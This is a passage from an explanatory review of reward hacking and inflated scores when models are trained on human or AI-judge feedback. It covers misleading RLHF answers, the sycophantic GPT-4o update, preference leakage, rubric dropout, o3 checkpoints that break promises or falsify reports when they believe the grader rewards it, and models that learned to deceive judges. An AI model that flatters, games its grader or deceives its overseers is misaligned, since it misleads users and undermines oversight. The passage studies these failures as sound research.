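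The programming experiment had a milder form of the same problem. It cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have rewarded dense code, which is harder for graders to understand. But they would be somewhat surprised if these limits accounted for most of the effect on APPS.

They corrected one of the three experiments, QuALITY with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model in training, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52 to 50 percent. In another run they kept Llama 3.1 but again left out the text that was missing from the original experiment, and accuracy stayed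 close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

The second run shows that access to the passage made the large gain in accuracy possible. The run does not support their stronger claim that the missing text alone caused the original reward hacking, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls. With the newer model, accuracy did not fall even when the text was missing, so the change of model or the added reasoning must also have mattered.

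Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human grading or correct the other two experiments. They agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, which they call "clearly true" in theory and say has happened in commercial products. But they argue that these experiments show little about how strong the effect is in standard training, and that the reported effects are probably much too large.

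The original team replied that it had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. It also said that widely used training software often cuts off long inputs, although leading AI companies probably have the resources to avoid this. The team still describes the misleading behaviour as unintended, but accepts that intention is a matter of degree.

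The first part of the reply is only partly convincing. The graders had three minutes with the passage and could search it for a quotation, so a reward model that sees none of it imitates them poorly. According to Chandna and colleagues, the paper never mentions the missing information. A table in its appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the passage. But the table also omits the passage from the trained model's inputs, although that model received part of it, so a reader could not have learned from the table which model saw what.

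The code errors gave correctness little chance to rise, so the QuALITY experiments are weaker evidence about normal training. The experiments still show that people can become much worse at spotting errors once a system has learned to sound convincing, whatever caused it to learn that. Even though graders could consult the passage, they approved 65 to 70 percent of the trained models' wrong answers, compared with 41 to 47 percent before training.

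The programming experiment is better evidence that a flawed reward can have this effect, because the model trained to pass every test misled graders less. Cut-off text is unlikely to explain that difference if both training runs had the same length limits. But the experiment had only ten graders, and the increase in their error rate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

Nobody has yet published human ratings of the corrected QuALITY model. Its accuracy rose by 23 points, but human approval could have risen more if its wrong answers also became more convincing.

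*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers separate but less direct evidence. After training on feedback, more than 80 percent of a model's answers received the top evaluator rating, a 48 percent increase, while misleading language also became more common. On a test of political neutrality, vague "weasel words" increased by 9.8 percent and empty rhetoric by 6.1 percent. Approval and misleading language can therefore rise together, but determining how much of the approval was mistaken would require known answers.

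### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, then a model in its commercial product ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update that made the model flatter users, encourage their anger and urge impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

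OpenAI published two accounts of its sycophantic GPT‑4o update within a week. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

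Before the release, OpenAI ran several checks. One was an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and the company compared their responses with those of other users.

| Check before release | Source of the evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Favourable |
| Offline evaluations | Test sets for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
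| Expert testing | Staff who knew OpenAI's guidelines for model behaviour | Some thought the model felt "slightly off" |

OpenAI says that training and the A/B test both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Even if no one took part in both, a general preference for agreeable replies would have raised the reward in training and the ratings in the test. OpenAI does not describe the offline evaluations or the expert testing as using these ratings. But the experts were not wholly independent of the training, because some of its other reward signals measured whether answers followed the same behaviour guidelines.

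The experts' doubts were vague. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy during the hands-on testing. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable results from users. It released the update because users liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Shared user ratings can't explain the whole failure, because the offline evaluations also looked good. OpenAI's release checks included no test specifically for sycophancy, so those evaluations could have missed the problem even if they weren't biased towards agreeable answers. The company also called its explanation of the training an early assessment and didn't publish a measurement of how much the thumbs-up data contributed. The episode is therefore a plausible case of inflation in a commercial product, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how large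 the inflation was.

User feedback also helped OpenAI discover the problem while it monitored early use for two days after the release. Users' reactions to a model over several days can differ from their quick ratings of single replies. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and add tests for sycophancy. It also committed to blocking future releases over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good.

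## One AI judge for both the reward and the score

Measuring how much of a gain comes from overlap requires scoring the same outputs twice, once with a grader who shares something with the training and once with a grader who doesn't. This is easier with AI judges, because researchers can send the same answers to a second model instead of recruiting a second team of people. The clearest measurements of inflation therefore come from experiments in which a language model supplied the training signal and researchers scored the results with both that model and another.

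Meta made an early comparison of this kind in 2023, while developing its chatbot Llama 2 Chat. To save money and time, its researchers used their own reward models to choose among versions of the chatbot. They also used them to compare its answers with ChatGPT's. From the third round of training onwards, Llama 2 Chat won more than half of these comparisons on both helpfulness and safety. But the researchers warned that their reward models might favour their own chatbot, so they had GPT-4 judge the same comparisons. Llama 2 Chat's lead shrank, although the latest version still won more than 60 percent of the time.

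The difference between the two judges is an imprecise measure of inflation because OpenAI made both GPT-4 and ChatGPT. GPT-4 may have favoured ChatGPT's answers, just as Meta's reward models may have favoured Llama 2 Chat's. Human graders gave Llama 2 Chat a smaller lead than GPT-4 did. In their comparisons with ChatGPT on about 4,000 other prompts, the largest version won 36 percent and tied 31.5 percent, or 52 percent if a tie counts as half a win.

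Meta also compared its reward model with a more general one trained on public preference data, to check whether the two diverged during training. It found no divergence and suggested that regular model updates may have prevented it.

### Two models and two judges

A more balanced design uses a different model for each judge. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) simulated two companies that each sell training data and rank the resulting models. GPT-4o played the first company's annotators, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the second's. The researchers chose these two models because they had almost the same Chatbot Arena rating at the time.

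GPT-4o and Claude each answered the same 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's, then had both copies answer 805 new questions. For each question, GPT-4o and Claude each chose the better of the two copies' answers.

| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers |
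|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.1% | 60.9% |

Claude's verdicts alone would not reveal a bias, because the copy trained on Claude's answers might simply be better. But both judges read the same pairs of answers, so a difference in quality cannot explain why they disagree. Let d be the share of questions on which a judge with no leaning towards either copy would choose the first. If GPT-4o leans towards the first copy by g points and Claude leans towards the second by c points, then

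d + g = 50.7 and d − c = 39.1, so g + c = 11.6

The design measures the sum of the two judges' leanings but not each judge's share. If the shares are equal, d is 44.9 percent and the copy trained on Claude's answers really is better. If the whole leaning is Claude's, the copies are about equally good. Any taste that the two judges share moves both percentages in the same direction, so d includes it and the design cannot detect it.

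Bansal and Maini also calculate a separate self-bias for each judge, 12.9 percent for GPT-4o and 10.5 percent for Claude. The percentages differ because they divide the same number, 93, by different totals. GPT-4o chose the first copy 93 more times than Claude did, so Claude necessarily chose the second copy 93 more times than GPT-4o did. Bansal and Maini instead suggest that the difference may reflect how the judges evaluate.

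In Elo ratings, the first copy trails by 81 points when Claude is the judge and leads by 7 when GPT-4o is. An 88-point change could decide which developer appears to be ahead on a public leaderboard.

The simulation is weaker evidence about human annotators, whom the two AI models were meant to represent. For each company, a single model wrote all 10,000 answers, in a fairly uniform style, and then did all the judging. A real company's annotators write in many styles, and much of their personal taste averages out. The Mistral copies also learned by imitating written answers rather than from ratings, so they could pick up phrasing and layout directly. Human annotators who only rate answers might pass on much less of their taste, or tastes that these two models don't have.

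### Preference leakage

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version of the experiment and named the effect, in which an AI judge overrates a model because that model was trained on text written by the judge or a related model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two base models on each set of answers, then compared the copies in pairs on ArenaHard and on AlpacaEval 2.0, another set of open-ended questions.

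Their leakage score compares the win rate that a model gets from its own judge with the win rate it gets from the other model's judge. If these are w₁ and w₂, the score is

(w₁ − w₂) / (w₁ + w₂)

averaged over the two models in the pair. For two equally good models, a score of 23.6 percent would mean that each judge gives its own model about 62 percent of the wins. The formula is equivalent to the one that Bansal and Maini used, and their two percentages average 11.7 on this scale.

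| Pair of judges | Score with Mistral 7B | Score with Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may still be biased despite the near-zero scores in the last row. If they favor similar answers, each will overrate the other's model about as much as its own, and the score will be close to zero. The scores are large when either is paired with Gemini, which fits this explanation but would also fit a bias that is mostly Gemini's.

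To find out how close the relationship must be, Li and colleagues varied it for the Mistral models trained on GPT-4o's and Gemini's answers.

| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers, and answered the same prompts | 19.3% |
| The same, with new prompts | 22.3% |
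| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but an older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The second and third rows matter for anyone choosing an independent judge. A developer may train a model on text from another model that has no obvious link to the judge. If that other model learned from the judge's answers, the developer's model may still inherit the judge's style. Developers rarely disclose enough about their training data for an outsider to trace such a link.

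The effect depended heavily on how the model learned. The score fell from 23.6 to 5.2 percent when the AI models only chose the better of two answers and the student learned from those choices through direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. This version is closer to the way overlapping judgments inflate scores after training on human feedback. The drop suggests that most of the bias in the main experiment came from copying the judge's writing. However, direct preference optimisation learns from a fixed set of comparisons. Reinforcement learning keeps generating new answers and rewarding those the judge scores highest, which gives the model more opportunity to find the judge's weaknesses.

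Style and layout seem to account for much of the leakage. When another model rewrote the answers to remove distinctive style while keeping the meaning, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. Removing distinctive formatting lowered it to 9.8 percent. The judges did no better than chance at identifying answers from their own students, so they probably weren't favouring the answers because they recognised them. But a small classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4 percent of the time, so the students' writing did carry traces of their teachers.

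These scores compare AI judges only with one another. In a separate test, Li and colleagues checked GPT-4's verdicts against human ones on comparisons between a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna, and an unrelated one. GPT-4 wrongly chose the related model at a rate 17.8 percentage points higher than it wrongly chose the unrelated one. Changing the judge's prompt didn't help, but adjusting its scores with a separate set of labelled examples cut the difference to 7.3 points.

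The effect on a real leaderboard looked small. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 is the judge, than on Chatbot Arena, where people vote. Three models are too few to separate leakage from other differences between the two leaderboards.

### Following two judges through a training run

Comparing finished models cannot show when a gain stops being real. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, scored a model repeatedly during training with both the judge that supplied its rewards and a judge that took no part in training. Their main experiment worked as follows:

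1. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, wrote 16 answers to each medical question in the training set.
2. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini checked every answer against a rubric written for that question, with about 30 criteria on average. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met.
3. Reinforcement learning made the answers with above-average rewards more likely.
4. After every 20 training steps, the current model answered the 1,000 questions in HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of the HealthBench conversations. None of these questions, and none of the criteria in their physician-written rubrics, appeared in training.
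5. Both gpt-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another developer, graded those answers with the physicians' rubrics.

Both scores rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and then declined, while gpt-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72 percent. The gap between the judges widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. A developer who looked only at the training judge's scores would have seen steady progress from step 240 to step 600, but Claude rated the model lower at step 600 than at step 240.

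In a second run, on science questions, Claude's score fell much more steeply, from a peak of 67.5 percent near step 200 to about 46 percent by step 600. This rise and fall resembles what Gao and colleagues found with learned reward models. In both runs the test questions and criteria were new, so the model could not have gained by memorising them. It had learned ways of satisfying gpt-4o-mini that also worked on unfamiliar rubrics.

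Yang and colleagues base their conclusion on the curves moving apart, not on the size of the gap. Claude may simply be a stricter marker than gpt-4o-mini. If it always awarded 29 points fewer, the gap would be 29 points even for a model that had learned nothing about either judge, so it would be a mistake to call the whole final gap of 44 points inflation. But a constant difference in strictness would make the two curves rise and fall together, so it could not make one rise while the other fell.

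The curves could still separate if Claude's strictness changed as the answers changed. For example, Claude might grade the style that training produced especially harshly, as the hostile specialists did in the earlier example. Yang and colleagues acknowledged this possibility and looked for evidence of it in the grading and the answers.

At step 600, gpt-4o-mini passed and Claude failed 41.5 percent of all medical criteria, while the reverse happened for only 2.5 percent. This would also happen if Claude were merely stricter, so it is weak evidence. The text of the answers is better evidence. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfy criteria about structure but contain little information. On the science questions, every late answer ran to the maximum permitted length. These changes are unlikely to be improvements that Claude's grading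 missed.

Developers don't train with the better judge because of the cost. Claude cost at least 20 times as much per word as gpt-4o-mini, and training requires a verdict on every answer at every step. Grading 1,000 answers once every 20 steps costs much less.

### Changing the rubric at every step

Rubric dropout, the researchers' remedy, makes the reward harder to exploit. At each training step, the software ignores a random 30 or 50 percent of each rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three. A trick that satisfies one generic criterion, such as "well-organized", therefore earns a reward only some of the time. All 16 answers to a question are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. The final evaluation uses the full rubric.

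| Training reward for Qwen3-8B | Medical: peak | Medical: average over steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% of criteria dropped | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% of criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

All the percentages in the table are Claude's scores. Dropping criteria barely raised the peak, but it slowed the decline that followed, by 1 to 2 points on medicine and 6 to 7 on science. Scores still fell. With half the criteria dropped, the science score ended 16.4 points below its peak, compared with 21.5 for the full rubric. A developer who used Claude's scores to stop training at the peak would have got a higher score than any of these late averages, with or without dropping criteria.

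The medical improvement may also be due to chance. Yang and colleagues ran most settings only once, but they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medicine twice with half the criteria dropped. Its scores late in training averaged 26.2 percent in one run and 23.1 percent in the other, compared with 23.2 percent for the model trained on the full rubric. The gain was therefore 3 points in the first run and absent in the second. The 22-point fall on the science questions is much larger than this variation, so the evidence that the judges diverged is stronger than the evidence that dropping criteria helps.

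Dropping individual criteria works less well when several criteria in a rubric cover the same point. One medical rubric had several differently worded criteria about the age at which children most often suffer a common elbow injury, so removing one left others that rewarded the same sentence. The researchers therefore tried dropping similar criteria together, which raised the late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in the six comparisons they report. In an earlier pair of runs with the 4-billion-parameter medical model, however, dropping criteria individually scored 1.1 points higher.

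### Gains that shrink and gains that survive

Inflation is not clear in every experiment with a second judge. In *Autorubric*, the judge that supplied the rewards, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the model at 0.756 before training and 0.795 after it, a gain of 0.039. The gain was 0.023 when a second judge, GPT-5.4-mini, did the scoring. The difference is about 40 percent of the first judge's gain, but it may not be inflation, because the second judge's result is compatible with both no gain (p = 0.243) and a gain as large as the first judge's. The first figure may also include some luck from choosing the best saved version, and the second judge graded fresh answers.

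Another experiment in *Autorubric* produced a larger difference without training a model. Llama 3.1 8B followed written instructions to review ten scientific papers. Gemini graded the reviews against a ten-point rubric, and a language model used that feedback to rewrite the instructions.

| Instructions given to the reviewing model | Score from Gemini 3 Flash | Score from GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
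| One vague line | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Rewritten using Gemini's feedback | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Written by experts | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The rewritten instructions improved the score by 0.38 with Gemini as the judge and by 0.16 with GPT-5.4-mini. The top two also switched places, with the rewritten instructions slightly ahead of the experts' version under Gemini and slightly behind it under GPT-5.4-mini. Overlap can cause this kind of reversal, but ten papers are too few to establish it, and GPT-5.4-mini again graded a fresh set of reviews. Both judges rated the rewritten instructions much better than the vague ones, so a good part of that improvement was probably real.

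The gains held up better in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. A team at the investment company Vanguard trained a small model to turn questions into search queries. Experts graded about 100 queries and explained their verdicts, and the team condensed the explanations into a rubric with four criteria. During training, an AI judge scored queries against this rubric, and that score made up 15 to 45 percent of the reward. The rest depended on whether the search found passages containing the known answer.

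On about 9,000 test questions, the best version with the rubric found the answer in the top three results 74.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.9 percent for a version trained on the search reward alone. This measure doesn't use an AI judge, so the model could not have raised it by learning what a judge scores highly. The measure closely resembles the search part of the reward, but that should, if anything, have helped the version trained on the search reward alone.

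The team then had a separate language model write an answer from the top three search results. Two judges that were not used in training compared each answer with the correct one. The average score they gave rose from 0.743 to 0.755 when the reward included the rubric. Both judges scored every version trained with the rubric higher than the version trained without it, whether the answering model received three search results or ten.

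These gains are small and come from a single dataset, but at least some of what the model learned from its judge was useful by other measures. The task may have made that easier, because a search query is short, with little room for headings, padding or confident prose, and most of the reward depended on whether the search succeeded. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the judge supplied the whole reward and the answers could be long.

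### When a model acts on what it thinks the grader wants

A policy can exploit a judge without any internal representation of the judge. If headings raise the reward, training makes headings more common. A more capable model might instead represent what its grader rewards and use that to choose its outputs. This is hard to detect, because a model whose goal is to please its grader and one whose goal is to help its user will behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour.

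In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the grader's preferences from users' preferences by giving models false beliefs about them. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the automated grader used in training prefers a certain coding style and users prefer the opposite. In the other set, the preferences are swapped. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set and then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. The documents described only what each party preferred, never how an AI model behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate.

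The styles were harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. If R₁ is how often a copy uses a style when it believes the grader likes it and users don't, and R₂ is how often it does so when the beliefs are reversed, the measure is

log(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − log(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

A positive number means the model sides with the grader. Rates of 80 and 40 percent, for example, give 1.79, and equal rates give 0.

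Højmark and colleagues applied this test to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. Results changed comparatively little in contests that did not involve the grader, such as users against leadership. If later checkpoints had merely become better at learning from the documents, those results should have changed as well.

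The researchers then tested a moral choice in a programming task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the task only by using it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finished tasks | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
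|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The late checkpoint could therefore look very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it believed about its grader.

The researchers tested the method on models that they had trained to please a particular party. It correctly identified most of them, although a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. The method also found a larger leaning towards the grader in two models whose training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had taught them to cheat on coding tests. In one of them, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

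The evidence about training over time comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. The increase was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others. Training on false documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. In the early checkpoint, for instance, both sets of documents made broken promises less common, perhaps because all the documents drew attention to honesty.

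Højmark and colleagues' result bears on how far a separate judge can be trusted, although they did not measure inflated scores. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the policy had adapted to gpt-4o-mini, and Claude could reveal the problem because it did not reward the same tricks. A model that works out what its current grader rewards could also adapt to a new judge, if it can guess what that judge rewards. The new judge could then give an inflated score even if it had no part in the training.

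## Different AI judges with the same rubric or the same errors

A second judge can also give an inflated score even when the model has no information about that judge. If the second judge grades with the rubric that shaped the training rewards, neither judge will account for what the rubric leaves out. If it tends to make the same errors as the training judge, it will approve many of the same bad answers, even when a different company built it.

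Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI studied both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they did one training run with rewards from gpt-4o-mini, a weak judge, and another with rewards from GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger one. A reference panel of three models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers with the same rubrics but was not used in training.

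### How much new credit the panel rejects

To separate real improvement from the training judge's mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria that the model had just begun to satisfy. They repeated three steps after every 25 steps of training:

1. The current model answered 300 test prompts.
2. The training judge marked each criterion as met or unmet. A criterion was newly credited if the judge marked it as met now but had not done so at the previous check.
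3. The panel graded the same answers. A new credit counted as incorrect only if all three members rejected it.

The exploitation rate is the total weight of the incorrect new credits divided by the total weight of all new credits. Suppose the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight. If all three panel members reject four of them and only two members reject a fifth, the rate is 40 percent, because a credit counts as incorrect only when all three members reject it.

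| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel's majority before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | Medical | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| gpt-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92.1% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The early medical gains from training with the weak judge were partly real. The panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then levelled off while gpt-4o-mini's score kept rising. On HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, the same model's score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316. Yang and colleagues found a similar split between two judges in experiments with rubric dropout.

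When the team repeated the weak-judge medical run with larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The weak judge gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. The team sorted 53,447 incorrect credits from the four runs. In 36 percent of them, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35 percent, it gave credit for something the answer only implied, and in 29 percent it accepted a related claim in place of the required one. OpenAI made both judges, and OpenAI models also described and sorted the mistakes, so judges from other developers might show more variety.

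The exploitation rate is a cautious estimate only if the panel's unanimous rejections are correct. To check this, the team compared the panel's grading with about 3,200 expert labels in each subject, using macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising passes and fails. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and the rule of unanimous rejection scored 80.5 on medicine and 80.3 on science. Combining the three models therefore matched the experts' verdicts no better than the best single member did. The experts had labelled answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo to other prompts, so this comparison does not show how accurate the panel was on the trained models' answers.

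Because panel grading is expensive, the researchers also tried a check that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The closer the two likelihoods are, the better the model has learned to follow the rubric unprompted. Within each run, this measure rose and fell with the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). With the weak judge, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. However, it only measures how well the model has learned the rubric, so it cannot detect what the rubric leaves out.

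### The same judges with and without the rubric

To look for gaps in the rubric itself, Mahmoud and colleagues compared how the untrained model and the medical model trained with the strong judge answered 500 prompts. The three panel models judged each pair of answers with the rubric and without it. Without the rubric, they rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall.

The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when they didn't. Among the 432 prompts where neither comparison ended in a tie, the figures are 86.3 and 82.2 percent. On 304 of those prompts, the judges' preference depended on the rubric: they chose the trained model when they had it and the untrained model when they didn't.

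| Quality, rated without the rubric | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The same three models judged both times, so the reversal must come from what the researchers asked them to judge, not from a difference between the judges. A new panel using the old rubric would therefore still have produced a misleading result.

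The instructions without a rubric weren't neutral either, because they told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. A reader who wants an exhaustive list might prefer the trained model more often than these judges did. The lower rating for factual correctness is harder to explain as a matter of taste.

Training with the strong judge still lowered overall quality less than training with the weak one. The fall was less than half as large on medical prompts, and on science prompts it was 0.31 points instead of 1.65. Even in the science run with the strong judge, the judges without a rubric preferred the trained model only 37.6 percent of the time.

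### Why a rubric might reward worse answers

The team suggests this happens because rubrics mostly reward an answer for including things. A language model classified 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 percent. Someone who can list the facts a good answer should contain still can't list every way in which an answer might be wrong, bloated or off the point.

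The changes during training fit this explanation. The share of criteria for including something that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of criteria for avoiding something that it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Answers that met more of the inclusion criteria made more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the proportion of incorrect claims was no higher (−0.01). Longer answers therefore seem to have contained more errors mainly because they made more claims.

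The reversal was much weaker on HealthBench, where penalties carry 22.5 percent of the weight. Excluding ties, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 68 percent of prompts, and judges without it preferred the untrained model on 57 percent. The overall rating without a rubric fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the team's own prompts. This smaller fall may be partly because the answers grew less on HealthBench. HealthBench's more balanced rubrics cannot explain it, because the model never trained on them and the judges giving these ratings did not see them.

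Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence for the cause as correlational. They suggest testing this by retraining with different rubric weights or added penalties. They trained each configuration only once. No people graded the comparisons with and without the rubric, so the panel could share a bias against long answers that patients or doctors would not have.

*Judging the Judges* includes an experiment closer to the proposed test. When GPT-OSS-120B supplied the rewards for a different small model, 97 percent of the small model's answers reached a 4,000-character limit, up from 4 percent before training. With gpt-4o-mini as the training judge, 43 percent did. Adding a length penalty reduced that to 0.2 percent, and the HealthBench score rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314, so much of the extra length was unnecessary for a good rubric score. However, the test cut off long answers, which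 gave shorter ones an advantage.

The same experiment also shows that sharing a judge does not guarantee the highest score. The final judge, gpt-4o-mini, gave higher scores to the models trained with Gemini (0.310) and DeepSeek (0.317) as judges than to the model trained with gpt-4o-mini as judge and no length penalty.

### Judges with equal agreement can train very different models

Developers usually choose an AI judge by how often it agrees with trusted labels. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agreement predicts how well a judge works as a source of rewards. Their "gold-standard" judge, GPT-OSS-120B, rated answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its ratings, then used each of these small judges to supply the rewards for training other models. Some of the small judges gave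 a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. The gold-standard judge then scored the models trained on these rewards, using 1,000 new prompts.

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold-standard judge (alpha × 100) | Gold-standard scores of the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | Low by the end of training |
| 14B, immediate score, using rubrics from the gold-standard judge | 89.7 | Low by the end of training |
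| 8B, reasoning learned through rewards alone | 86.0 | Low by the end of training |
| 4B, reasoning first copied from the gold-standard judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning first copied from the gold-standard judge | 89.3 | High |

The third and fourth judges had almost identical agreement but opposite results. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but the models trained with it still failed. One likely reason is that the researchers measured agreement on 738 ordinary answers, while training pushes a model towards unusual ones. Developers face the same problem when they validate human graders only on outputs from before training.

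The high scores were misleading too. When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the models had learned to deceive the gold-standard judge instead of writing good answers. Rewriting that judge's instructions several times did not stop the models from fooling it.

GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training, made the same mistake when it judged the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2. The benchmark used different prompts from training, and GPT-4.1 compared each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline instead of rating them. One of the deceptive models, built on Llama 3.1 8B, won 89.6 percent of the time, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 percent and behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4 percent. A developer who treated GPT-4.1 as an independent check would have concluded that an 8-billion-parameter model was among the best creative writers available.

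The same model won only 39.1 percent of the time on the benchmark's other, harder prompts, and models built on two other base models did not do as well. OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and the gold-standard judge, so the experiment does not show whether a judge from another company would also have been misled.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, including both of these experiments. They conclude that how often a judge errs matters less than whether the policy can find and reproduce the errors. Random errors mostly slow learning, while an error the policy can trigger at will can ruin training even if it was rare at first. They also cite a test in which a judge rejected 68 percent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a stronger model's.

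Gupta and Joshi distinguish errors by the judge from flaws in the rubric, because a better judge corrects only the errors. They also warn that the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and several of the main results rest on one run or one pairing of policy and judge.

### How often different models make the same errors

A judge from another developer would usually catch what the training judge missed if language models made unrelated errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' errors are related, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

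| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

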